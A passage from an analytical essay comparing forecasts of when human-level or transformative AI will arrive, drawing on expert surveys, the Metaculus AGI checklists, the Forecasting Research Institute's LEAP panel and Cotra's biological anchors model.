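In the 2023 survey, answers to the fixed-years question put the 50 per cent date for HLMI at 2057, 34 years away, while answers to the fixed-probabilities question put it at 2040, 17 years away. The published date of 2047 comes from giving both groups equal weight, and Grace and colleagues do not know which group is more accurate. The fixed-years question also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Sarma and colleagues put effects of this kind at 10 to 15 years, a little less than the 17-year gap here.

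Perhaps the form of the question influences the answer. Respondents asked for the year by which HLMI is 90 per cent likely have to accept that it will almost certainly come. Respondents asked for its probability within 10 years can write a small number, and may then raise it cautiously for 20 and 50 years. Whatever the reason, one group thought HLMI more likely than not within 20 years and the other thought it less likely than not, although respondents were assigned to the groups at random.

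Averaging thousands of answers cancels errors that point in different directions, but it does not remove an error that the question's wording causes in everyone. Grace and colleagues also warn that the uncertainty band around the 2023 average is narrower than the 2022 band because more people answered, not because researchers had come to agree. Individual forecasts still ranged very widely.

The average also depends on who answers the survey. Respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others did. The respondents are experts in building AI but are not known to be good at forecasting, and subject specialists have often forecast badly.

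The surveys are better evidence of how opinion is changing. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes nearly all the questions as identical to those of 2016 and 2022. If the wording makes forecasts 10 years too early or too late, the error is probably similar each time, so changes between surveys reflect changes in what researchers think. The forecast date for HLMI hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, and another five by the end of 2024.

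### The 2024 survey and the forecast about mathematics

For the December 2024 survey, AI Impacts sent invitations to researchers at 19,874 addresses who had published at the same six venues in 2023. About 10 per cent answered, and 1,580 respondents remained after the team removed people invited by mistake. Portfolio's definition of HLMI matches the earlier one. The team still could not explain the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts.

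They also warned that the sample probably contained too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish much less at these venues. This would have made the dates too late if those employees expect faster progress than academics do, which seems likely, since their chief executives do. The survey was also more than 18 months old when the results appeared, a long time by the standards of 2025 and 2026.

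One of its forecasts has already failed. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the researchers' median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054, four years later than in the 2023 survey, even though the HLMI date had moved five years earlier. Respondents thus expected machines to surpass people at every task 12 years before solving a Millennium Prize problem.

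In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI models, to one of these problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for how fluids flow. By October, Todd adds, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The Navier–Stokes solution came 21 months after the survey, instead of the forecast of about 30 years. The forecast was off by a little more than that difference, because the survey counts a task as "feasible" once one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to, which is easier than actually solving the problem.

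A 50 per cent date of 2054 leaves some probability for 2026. If the chance were the same every year, even odds at 30 years would imply about 4 per cent for the first 21 months. Events that unlikely do happen, and this single case can't show that the researchers' other dates are equally wrong. But other forecasters made the same mistake. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert on a standing forecasting panel gave AI a 60 per cent chance of solving a Millennium problem by 2040, even though the question also counted substantially helping to solve one.

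Todd's explanation is that problems with known answers, which AI was learning to solve quickly, seemed very different from problems that require a new idea. Researchers had made a similar misjudgement about writing. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that in 2016 they gave AI an even chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2049. Three years later, after language models had begun to improve, respondents to *Forecasting AI Progress* put that date at 2034.

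The failed forecast is also a reason to distrust the late FAOL dates, and so the size of the gap between HLMI and FAOL. When researchers had to name something specific that would be especially hard for AI, many chose mathematics, both in the list of tasks and as one of the last jobs to be automated. At least in this case, naming a hard example led them to a date that was far too late. The FAOL dates came from people who had just done the same kind of exercise. This evidence is limited, because proving theorems is only part of a mathematician's job.

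The September 2026 solution of a Millennium problem is a much weaker reason to move the HLMI date up to the present. In 2023 the researchers expected AI to wire a house in 17 years, write a high-quality machine learning paper in 19, prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 22 and solve a Millennium problem in 27. These abilities don't have to arrive in that order, so the solution doesn't show that AI can already do the other three. HLMI, as the surveys define it, still requires a machine that can wire a house more cheaply than an electrician.

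## How Metaculus and the LEAP panel define AGI so that forecasts can be scored

Karnofsky granted that "transformative AI" was too vague to give to superforecasters. Two organisations have tried to write questions about AGI that can be scored. Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, uses checklists of tests that an AI has to pass. The Forecasting Research Institute asks a standing panel, most of them AI experts, to vote on whether AGI exists. In the spring of 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for AGI was 2033, while the institute's experts gave 2050. These forecasts came from different people, but they were also about different events.

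### The two checklists

Metaculus has two questions about when AGI will arrive, each with a list of four criteria the system must meet. The one with easier criteria opened in January 2020 as *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, and Metaculus has since renamed its target "weakly general AI". The harder question, about "general AI", also appears word for word on the prediction market Manifold as *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

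| Ability | "Weakly general AI" | "General AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a text-only Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former contest for chatbots | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Understanding and knowledge | Score 90% on Winogrande, a test of what ambiguous pronouns refer to | Average 90% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects |
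| Problem solving | Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Solve 90% of the interview-level programming problems in APPS, with one attempt at each |
| Acting in an environment | Learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | Control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from written instructions |

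Both questions require a single "unified" system that can, for example, explain its answer to a question or name the parts of the model car while assembling it. A bundle of specialised programs doesn't qualify, so Karnofsky's set of systems could automate all of science without meeting either definition.

The harder question resolves as soon as someone demonstrates a system that meets all the criteria, its developers credibly state that it can meet them, or a committee decides by majority vote that it does. The committee consists of the question's author and two AI experts whom the author chooses. The official date is the day the system and its abilities first became public, so Metaculus could decide in 2028 that general AI had arrived in 2026.

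The harder question used to require 75 per cent in every MMLU subject as well as the 90 per cent average, but the version in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, from March 2026, requires only the average. Under the old rule, an AI that knew virology perfectly could have failed because the answer key was wrong. When Aryo Gema and colleagues checked part of MMLU in 2024, they found errors in more than half of the virology questions they examined.

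### What AI has passed, and what sets the date

AI has met several of the items, at least in substance. GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 in SAT mathematics in 2023, at about the 89th percentile, but its training data covered much of the public internet, so nobody can show that it included fewer than ten SAT exams. Models tuned for Winogrande had scored above 90 per cent on it by 2022. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges who chatted for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5 identified GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time. OpenAI's o1 model averaged 92 per cent on MMLU in 2024. Developers now mostly use harder coding tests than APPS, so an AI may well have met that item without anybody publishing the score.

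Both Metaculus questions were still unresolved in the second half of 2026. On the easier list, the items in doubt are the game *Montezuma's Revenge* and the condition on training data. Programs have explored all of the game, but only after far more than 100 hours of play. On the harder list, the items in doubt are the two-hour conversation and the model car.

A system completes a checklist only when it passes every item, so its chance of completing the list can't be higher than its chance of passing the least likely item. Suppose an AI has a 95 per cent chance of passing each of three tests by 2028, and a 20 per cent chance of passing a fourth. Its chance of passing all four is at most 20 per cent, and further progress on the three easier tests would hardly raise it. If the checklist includes a robotics test, a forecaster who thinks robots will be too clumsy to pass it until 2035 should give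 a date after 2035 for general AI, however well language models reason.

The median forecasts have moved in both directions:

| When | "Weakly general AI" | "General AI" |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | – | mid-2057 |
| 2023 | 2026 | October 2031 |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | – |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Spring 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

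The figures for 2022 and 2023 come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. In the latest forecast, the middle half of the probability runs from September 2026 to November 2029 for the weaker target and from March 2028 to October 2036 for the stronger one.

From 2023 until the spring of 2026, the forecast for weakly general AI stayed roughly two to three years ahead. Although AI improved enormously over that period, Metaculus users pushed the date back by more than a year between July 2025 and the spring of 2026. Meeting the remaining criteria may depend less on what AI can do than on whether anyone bothers to demonstrate it under the right conditions. Companies have little commercial reason to show that a model can learn a 1984 video game in under 100 hours.

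The median forecast on another Metaculus question is that superintelligence will arrive 28 months after weakly general AI. Counting from September 2027, that gives January 2030, ten months before the forecast for "general AI". Medians don't strictly add up, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for general AI. Still, the order makes some sense if forecasters imagine a superintelligence that doesn't yet have a robot capable of building the model Ferrari.

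Comparisons of forecasts often ignore such details. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) places Metaculus on the same chart as individual researchers, under the definition "Most purely cognitive labor is automatable at better quality, speed, and cost than humans". The post acknowledges that this definition fits some of the forecasters only loosely. That is certainly true of Metaculus, whose harder question requires physical work and sets no limit on cost. The chart is more useful for showing whether forecasts moved earlier or later. The Metaculus forecast moved later during 2025, as did those of several researchers, and every forecaster who updated between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date.

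### Passing the list without being general

Each item stands in for a wider ability. A person who can build the model car can probably also mend a bicycle, and a person who passes a two-hour interrogation can probably hold down an office job, because people use the same general abilities for many skills. An AI, however, can learn the skill on the list without the others. Training a system for four known tests is easier than building one that can learn almost anything, so the first system to pass may well be unable to do much else that the question's author had in mind.

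Metaculus requires a unified system to keep a set of narrow skills from counting as general intelligence. This rules out four separate programs behind one menu, but not one large model that developers trained heavily on pronoun puzzles, exams and an old video game. Metaculus in effect acknowledged this limitation when it renamed the easier question to use the term "weakly general".

The harder list may have the same weakness. Traders in the Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76 per cent chance that the AI that resolves the Metaculus question will not deserve to be called AGI. Only a handful of people have traded in the market, and its creator will decide the outcome by personal judgement, so the figure is little more than the opinion of a few interested users.

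A checklist can also exclude AI that its author would have wanted to include. The systems that solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026 don't count as general AI if they can't assemble the model Ferrari. To pass as a person for two hours, a system that has surpassed people in every intellectual field would have to hide its ability by answering as slowly as a person and showing no more knowledge than a person has.

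### A definition that a panel applies

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and a sample of the public every month. Its median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. In the panel's first surveys, of 339 experts, Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

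The eighth survey, or wave, ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. As Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) explains, AGI meant a commercially available AI system that meets these conditions:

- It outperforms an employee at the 90th percentile, by the standards of 2025, in every occupation that is mainly non-physical, across all sectors.
- In each of those occupations it does so on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
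- Running it costs at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Panellists forecast whether and when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave this an 80 per cent chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it does happen, the median date was 2050 for experts, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. For superforecasters it was 2047.

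The institute's heading for this result gives 2050 as the median without mentioning the assumption. Multiplying the dated probabilities by 80 per cent removes it:

| By | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Allowing for the chance that it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

On these figures, the experts' overall probability reaches 50 per cent in about 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines the medians of two separate questions, but it is a fairer comparison with the Metaculus dates.

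A footnote to the same post defines AGI differently, as a commercial system that exceeds top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This raises the standard from the 90th percentile to the best person, but drops the cost limit, the vote and the requirement to succeed in every occupation. A system that beat the best people at 95 per cent of non-physical work tasks, but was poor at everything a few professions do, would be AGI under the footnote's definition but not the main text's. The experts' dates seem to be for the main text's definition, because the post gives it with the results, but a reader who checks the footnote will think the experts were forecasting something else.

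The panel also forecast AI's overall effect by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their impact on society. On average, experts gave AI a 24 per cent chance of being a technology of the millennium, like agriculture, and an 11 per cent chance of being something even larger, comparable to the rise of humans. The total of 35 per cent is higher than the chance of AGI by 2040 implied by the table, which is a little over 20 per cent. The comparison is loose because the first figure comes from averages and the second from medians, but it suggests that many experts think AI could change the world as much as agriculture did without meeting the panel's definition of AGI.

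### Which clause delays the date most

The institute's summary doesn't include forecasts for versions of the definition with one clause removed, so how much each clause affects the forecast is open to argument.

The cost limit probably matters least. It is looser than the standard in the AI researcher surveys, which requires machines to be cheaper than people, and it counts only the cost of running the system, not training it. If the first sufficiently capable AI cost 500 times as much as human labour, and the price of the same ability fell tenfold each year, AI with that ability would meet the limit after two years.

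Where quality is easy to measure, an AI that is improving quickly might go from the level of the median professional to the 90th percentile in a year or two. Todd reports that the best AI score on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, rose from 40 to 94 per cent between the end of 2025 and September 2026. Progress could take longer in management or diplomacy, where excellent work is harder to define and so harder to train for. Because the standard is 2025 performance, people who get better with the help of later AI don't raise it.

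The "every occupation" clause looks like the largest source of delay, because the definition is met only when AI reaches the standard in the last of several hundred occupations. Suppose, for illustration, that AI reaches the standard in the average non-physical occupation in 2032, and that the dates for 300 occupations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of five years. The last occupation would then fall in about 2046, or in about 2035 if the standard deviation were one year. How much this clause delays AGI therefore depends on how unevenly AI's abilities spread across jobs, which experts disagree about.

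The clause also covers some jobs in which being human is an advantage in itself. Respondents to the AI researcher surveys were to ignore such work. The panel's published definition has no such exception, although the work of priests, psychotherapists and members of parliament is mainly non-physical. An AI that wrote better sermons than 90 per cent of priests could still fail if comforting the bereaved counts as several tasks and the bereaved want a person. The allowance of 10 per cent of tasks helps in some occupations, but in others the tasks that call for a human make up most of the job.

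Existing tests can't settle whether an AI meets the clause. *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Its full set has at least 30 tasks for each occupation, based on work that experienced professionals produced. It is one of the broadest comparisons of its kind, but it leaves out most occupations, and it compares finished work such as documents, which is easier to judge than a negotiation or a year of looking after a client. Success on it would show that AI can match good professionals at much of the work they deliver, but not that it can do 90 per cent of the tasks in every job.

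Forecasters also seem to react strongly to the word "occupation". The same reaction that produced the 69-year gap in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues may partly explain the panel's late date.

The effect of the vote is harder to predict. It could delay the date, because more than half of the panel must vote yes, and an expert who has doubted AGI for decades may want a lot of evidence. It could also bring the date forward, because panellists can't examine hundreds of occupations. They might vote yes once AI is plainly better at most office work and ignore the last few professions, which would undo much of the delay from the "every occupation" requirement. Requiring the system to be commercially available could also delay the date, if a company kept its best model to itself or a government banned its sale.

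### An earlier vote, and how the institute reported it

The institute had already relied on its panel's later judgment in one of LEAP's first questions, in 2025. Panellists were given a slow, a moderate and a rapid scenario for AI by the end of 2030. They forecast what percentage of the panel would then say that each scenario best matched what had happened.

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that even the slow scenario described AGI or something close to it. Anybody who expected AI to stagnate would have to choose a future in which machines already did a great deal of work in offices, homes and factories, and the answers would make the experts look more optimistic about AI than they were. A defender of the question, who had recommended a grant to the institute, replied that most abilities in the slow scenario were close to what AI could already do in 2025. Either way, "slow"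 had to include every future with less AI progress than the one described, so its share is a poor measure of how many panellists expected that particular future.

The institute made a plainer mistake when it reported that experts gave the slow scenario a 28 per cent chance. The experts had forecast that 28 per cent of the panel would choose it. Two panellists could both answer 28 per cent while holding very different beliefs. One may be certain that the panel will split 72 to 28 against "slow", and so think it has almost no chance of being the majority's verdict. The other may think there is a 28 per cent chance that everybody chooses "slow" and a 72 per cent chance that nobody does.

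After readers pointed this out, the institute corrected both its report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, so that the figures refer to shares of the panel. The 2026 AGI question avoids this confusion because it asks for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree.

Another complaint about the institute's summaries comes from Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), which objects that a post about the panel's fifth wave left out the full report's nuance on when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the 2050 heading similarly omits a condition.

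### Near-term forecasts that AI overtook

Nobody can score the 2050 forecast yet, but the panel also makes forecasts for the next few years. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, compared some of them with events in October 2026. Most had been too low, including several of Todd's own.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems | Median expert: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
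| FrontierMath | Todd, higher than most: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of software task AI completes with 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

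The programming forecast failed fastest. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that after the fourth wave closed on 20 December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent, the level the median expert had forecast for five years later. But the test set had only 15 problems, according to a note below the post. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, so the best single score rose fivefold while the number of problems that at least one AI could solve rose from three to five. Todd's later figure of 53 per cent corresponds to eight problems.

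Similarly, a forecast in the eighth wave was nearly reached before the survey closed. When the survey opened, the best AI could complete software tasks of about an hour and a half with 80 per cent success, and the median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, with three days of the survey left, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

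Todd gives two reasons for underestimating the pace of progress. First, in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. Second, Todd misjudged what steady progress looks like on a test. If a score doubles at regular intervals, going from 2 to 4 per cent takes as long as going from 10 to 20. A forecaster who sees a two-point gain and predicts another two points for the next period will soon be far too low.

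AI company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they predicted for six months ahead took six to 18 months. Todd may also have overestimated the revenue of the leading AI companies, with a median forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have had a large effect on GDP or employment.

This record is a good reason to move the panel's AGI date earlier, but it is unclear by how much. In forecasts that the institute assessed in September 2025, experts and superforecasters had already underestimated AI on three older benchmarks, so the error has persisted, usually in the same direction. But benchmarks consist of problems that developers can test and train on thousands of times. The panel's definition also covers jobs that nobody has written a test for, and there the experts' cautious forecasts about the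 economy have held up better than their cautious forecasts about mathematics.

It is also unknown whether people who forecast well over one year forecast well over 25. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a review of an earlier tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute hopes to learn more from questions that resolve in 2030. Meanwhile, the institute wants to find out which panellists did best on questions such as the one on LiveCodeBench Pro, and what they believe about other topics. The top quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60 per cent on that test by 2030. If the same people also expect AGI well before 2047, that would be a better reason to doubt the panel's median than the benchmark scores alone.

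## Cotra's estimate from the computing power of the brain

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to calculate a date for transformative AI instead of collecting dates from people, as surveys and prediction platforms do. Karnofsky relied on the result more than on any other evidence. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated how much computing power it would take to train a transformative AI and when a developer would be able to pay for it. The median date was about 2050. For this calculation, Cotra had to decide in advance what the AI could do and how developers would build it.

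Cotra first defined transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow about ten times as fast, at roughly 30 per cent a year instead of 3. To estimate what training would require, she needed a specific program that would cause this growth. She chose AI that can do almost everything people do in remote professional jobs, especially scientific research. Like the AI in Karnofsky's 2016 definition, such a program might cause the change either by taking over jobs or by developing some other technology.

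Cotra then assumed that developers would train one large neural network with the algorithms of 2020, after two to five years of adapting them to the task. This is narrower than Karnofsky's AI that automates science and technology, which could be many systems.

### How much training the AI needs

Cotra's main formula multiplies three quantities:

Training compute = F × H × (K × Pᵅ)

F is the number of arithmetic operations the AI performs in a "subjective second", the time it takes to read, say or do what a person would in one second. H is the horizon length, the number of subjective seconds the AI must work through to get one useful example to learn from. The last term is the number of examples needed for training. Cotra estimated from existing networks that this is about 1,700 × P⁰·⁸, where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network).

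The brain supplies F and, indirectly, P. Cotra put the brain at about 10¹⁵ operations a second and gave the AI ten times as many, to allow for architectures less efficient than the brain's. Existing networks perform a fairly constant number of operations per parameter, which implies about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses (connections between neurons). If each example takes nine hours, or about 32,000 seconds, the formula gives:

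10¹⁶ × 32,000 × 1,700 × (3 × 10¹⁴)⁰·⁸ ≈ 2 × 10³⁵ operations

GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, so the new AI would need more than 600 billion times as many. Cotra used a range of values for each quantity, and her median for this case is somewhat lower, at 3 × 10³⁴.

Cotra used six such comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. Three of them apply the formula to a brain-sized network and differ only in horizon length.

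| Anchor | What determines the amount of training | Median requirement with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain computes by the age of 32 | 10²⁸ operations | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of about 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, examples of several years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
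| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of about 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | What all animal brains have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor implies | – | 10% |

The lifetime anchor starts from the 10²⁴ operations that a brain performs in 32 years. Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000, partly because GPT-3 was trained on as much text as a person could read in about 100 lifetimes and was still far from transformative. She also removed most of the probability from amounts of computation that companies could already afford in 2020. She reasoned that if so little were enough, some company would have trained transformative AI by then, or at least earned a great deal from weaker versions. This raised the anchor's median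 from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ operations.

Cotra estimated that evolution used about 10⁴¹ operations. She multiplied about 10¹⁶ seconds of animal history by 10²⁵ operations a second, assuming that the typical ancestor was about as simple as a nematode worm. She thought it very likely that this amount, or less, would be enough to train transformative AI.

Cotra was sceptical of the genome anchor because it implies that some impressive abilities should already have been cheap to develop. If a network needed only as many parameters as a mouse has bytes of DNA, training an AI that learns an unfamiliar video game in an hour would have cost a few million dollars in 2020. Researchers had tried and failed to build AIs that learn this quickly.

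### The horizon length

Horizon length, the amount of work an AI must do before anyone can tell whether it did well, was the biggest source of uncertainty in Cotra's estimate. An AI learning to predict the next word gets feedback immediately, but one learning to run research projects might have to work for a year first, and a year of work takes about 30 million times as much computation as a second of it. Cotra thought every value from one second to several years was plausible, so three anchors that assume the same brain-sized network span seven orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

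This number depends on what the AI is assumed to be able to do. Work that comes in short, repetitive pieces provides training examples that take little computation. Cotra listed customer service calls, routine code, scheduling, tracking down citations and fiddly factory work, and in July 2020 she expected methods much like the existing ones to automate or greatly speed up more than 5 per cent of economically valuable labour. Skills whose results show only after months take a lot of computation to train, even when people find them no harder. The date of transformative AI therefore depends on which of these skills it needs.

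Cotra's main reason for expecting a long horizon was that transformative AI would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Existing training methods were far less efficient. GPT-3 trained on as much text as a person could read in about 3,000 years, and it was still much less useful than a person in almost every job that involves language. One way around this is meta-learning, in which developers train a network on many episodes of learning something new until it becomes a good learner. Each training example is then a whole episode of learning, so teaching an AI to pick up new video games in an hour takes examples about an hour long. Cotra estimated that this would have cost about $200 million in 2020 for a network smaller than a mouse's brain. Natural selection improved animals' ability to learn over generations that lasted months or years, so Cotra took a horizon of that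 length as the default starting guess.

She also gave reasons why it could be much shorter. A human judge can reward behaviour now for its later benefits, as adults praise children for brushing their teeth. Developers can break a long decision into short steps of reasoning and train the AI on those steps. Some skills learned on short tasks may also carry over to long ones, as the rules of addition work for numbers of any length.

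Most training would mix short and long examples, and the average horizon depends heavily on the mixture. In one of Cotra's illustrations, 80 per cent of the examples last one second, 80 per cent of the remainder last ten seconds, and so on up to a billion seconds. The average is then about 15 minutes. If the share at each step is 20 per cent instead of 80, the average is 4.4 years, about 150,000 times as long.

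Horizon length, which concerns training, differs from METR's time horizon, the length of task that a finished AI can complete at a given success rate. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a look back by the blogger Scott Alexander, treats them as the same thing and argues that the anchor based on seconds is ruled out because AI now completes tasks that take people hours. That doesn't follow, because an AI might complete an hour-long task without having trained on hour-long examples. If it does, that is evidence that short training examples are enough.

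### When somebody can afford it

The rest of the model compares the requirement, which falls over time, with the amount of computing that a developer can buy, which rises. Cotra assumed that better algorithms halve the requirement every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, until it is between 100 and 100,000 times lower. A dollar bought 10¹⁷ operations in 2020, and Cotra expected this number to double every two and a half years. She expected the largest training budget to be $1 billion in 2025, to double every two years until it reached about 1 per cent of the GDP of the largest economy, and then to grow only as fast as that economy.

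Under the medium-horizon anchor, for example, the requirement starts at 3 × 10³⁴, halves every two years and can fall by at most a factor of 1,000. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that each input has a single value and that budgets stop doubling in 2040 and then grow by 3 per cent a year.

| Year | Operations per dollar | Largest budget | Affordable | Required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | $6 billion | 9 × 10²⁷ | 9 × 10³² |
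| 2040 | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | $180 billion | 5 × 10³⁰ | 3 × 10³¹ |
| 2046 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | $220 billion | 3 × 10³¹ | 3 × 10³¹ |

The AI becomes affordable in about 2046. If the requirement in 2020 had been ten times higher, the date would be about 2054. If it had been ten times lower, the date would be about 2040, and if a hundred times lower, about 2037. A tenfold change in the requirement moves the date by less than two and a half years while budgets, hardware and algorithms are all improving quickly, and by more than seven years once hardware is almost the only thing still improving. The model can therefore produce a usable date from such uncertain inputs.

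Cotra repeated the calculation for every anchor, using ranges instead of single values, and combined the results using the weights. Her best guess was an 18 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2036 and an 80 per cent chance by 2100. She also published forecasts with more conservative and more aggressive assumptions, which *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* compares with her best guess. The median is 2090 in the conservative forecast, 2050 in the best guess and 2040 in the aggressive forecast.

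Strictly, these are probabilities that the training will be affordable. Somebody must still collect the data, decide to spend the money and train the model successfully. Cotra also left out outside interruptions to AI research, such as regulation. A reader later pointed out that governments could easily control the factories that make advanced chips, and that they have restricted nuclear power and human cloning.

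### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in December 2021 that the whole method was unsound. He said engineers will not copy the way brains and natural selection compute, so the amount of computation they use is no guide to how much an AI will need. He parodied the method by saying that, since the brain runs on about 20 watts, one might as well predict that AI will arrive when people can supply a computer with 20 watts. Comparisons with the brain also had a poor record. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec had used one to predict human-level AI in about 2010.

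Yudkowsky also thought that researchers would find better methods first. If the methods of 2020 would produce transformative AI only in the 2050s, thousands of people would have 30 years to look for other methods, so a forecast that assumes the methods stay the same will give too late a date.

Karnofsky replied the same month that the model is useful for bounding the date, not pinpointing it. The anchors can provide a bound without describing how developers will build the AI. If the methods of 2020 would work given enough computing power, and that much will be affordable by some year, better methods can only bring the AI sooner. Yudkowsky's expectation of better methods fits this reading well, since it is a reason to expect AI before that year.

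The bound depends on the assumption that scaling up the methods of 2020 would work. Cotra gave this a probability of about 80 per cent, for large but not astronomical amounts of computing. The model provides no bound for someone who thinks that neural networks of this type could never do original research, however large they were. A bound around the middle of the century also doesn't help someone choose between preparing for 2030 and preparing for 2045.

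According to Astral Codex Ten, no new method of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind has appeared as of 2026. The nearest candidate, introduced around 2024, is letting a model use much more computing to reason before it answers. Most of the improvement since 2020 has come from larger training runs and better algorithms of a familiar type, as Cotra assumed. But progress has been much faster than she assumed, so Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late an estimate.

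### The 2022 update

In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. She raised her probability of its arrival by 2036 from 15 to 35 per cent. (The 15 per cent was her overall judgement in 2020, slightly below the 18 per cent from her model.) She also gave a 15 per cent chance by 2030 and a 60 per cent chance by 2050.

Cotra didn't say how much of the ten years each reason accounted for, but she listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, and the first was a lower bar for the AI. In 2020 she had pictured AI that could do almost any remote job, and above all science. By 2022 she thought AI that automated most machine learning research and engineering would be enough. If human researchers would need ten years to get from some point to an AI scientist, AI that can do their work and makes progress ten times as fast would need one year.

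The next two reasons follow largely from this. AI that writes code for machine learning experiments doesn't have to learn unfamiliar skills as quickly as a person, because it can train on huge amounts of existing code. It might therefore not need meta-learning, which was Cotra's main reason for expecting a long horizon. Her view changed because she was considering a different kind of AI; she had seen little evidence in those two years that meta-learning required less computation than before. With short horizons more plausible, she also gave explicit weight to the possibility that transformative AI would require little more than scaling up a language model to about the size of a brain.

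New evidence mattered less to Cotra's revision. She had already expected deep learning to keep improving with scale, so its continued improvement raised her confidence only modestly. Progress on some benchmarks had been faster than forecasters predicted, which she counted as "some update" of uncertain size. Her remaining reasons were improvements to the model. She made investment in research respond to how useful AI becomes, and she corrected her estimate of how much computing a dollar bought in 2020, which had been too low by a factor of nearly ten.

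Most of the change appears to come from the lower bar and what follows from it. Cotra's order is only rough, though. The correction to the price of computing is listed last, yet in the simplified example above a factor of ten moves the date from 2046 to 2040.

Cotra was still forecasting the same economic effect, but she had changed her mind about which AI would be enough to cause it, and the earlier date depends on that judgement. One reader objected that researchers' time is not the main limit on AI progress, because the experiments that advance the state of the art also need enormous amounts of computing. Two of the benchmark results that had surprised forecasters came from fairly simple techniques and a great deal of computing power. If the reader is right, AI that does all the researchers' work would speed up progress by much less than ten times, and the AI needed to cause the economic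 effect would be closer to what Cotra specified in 2020.

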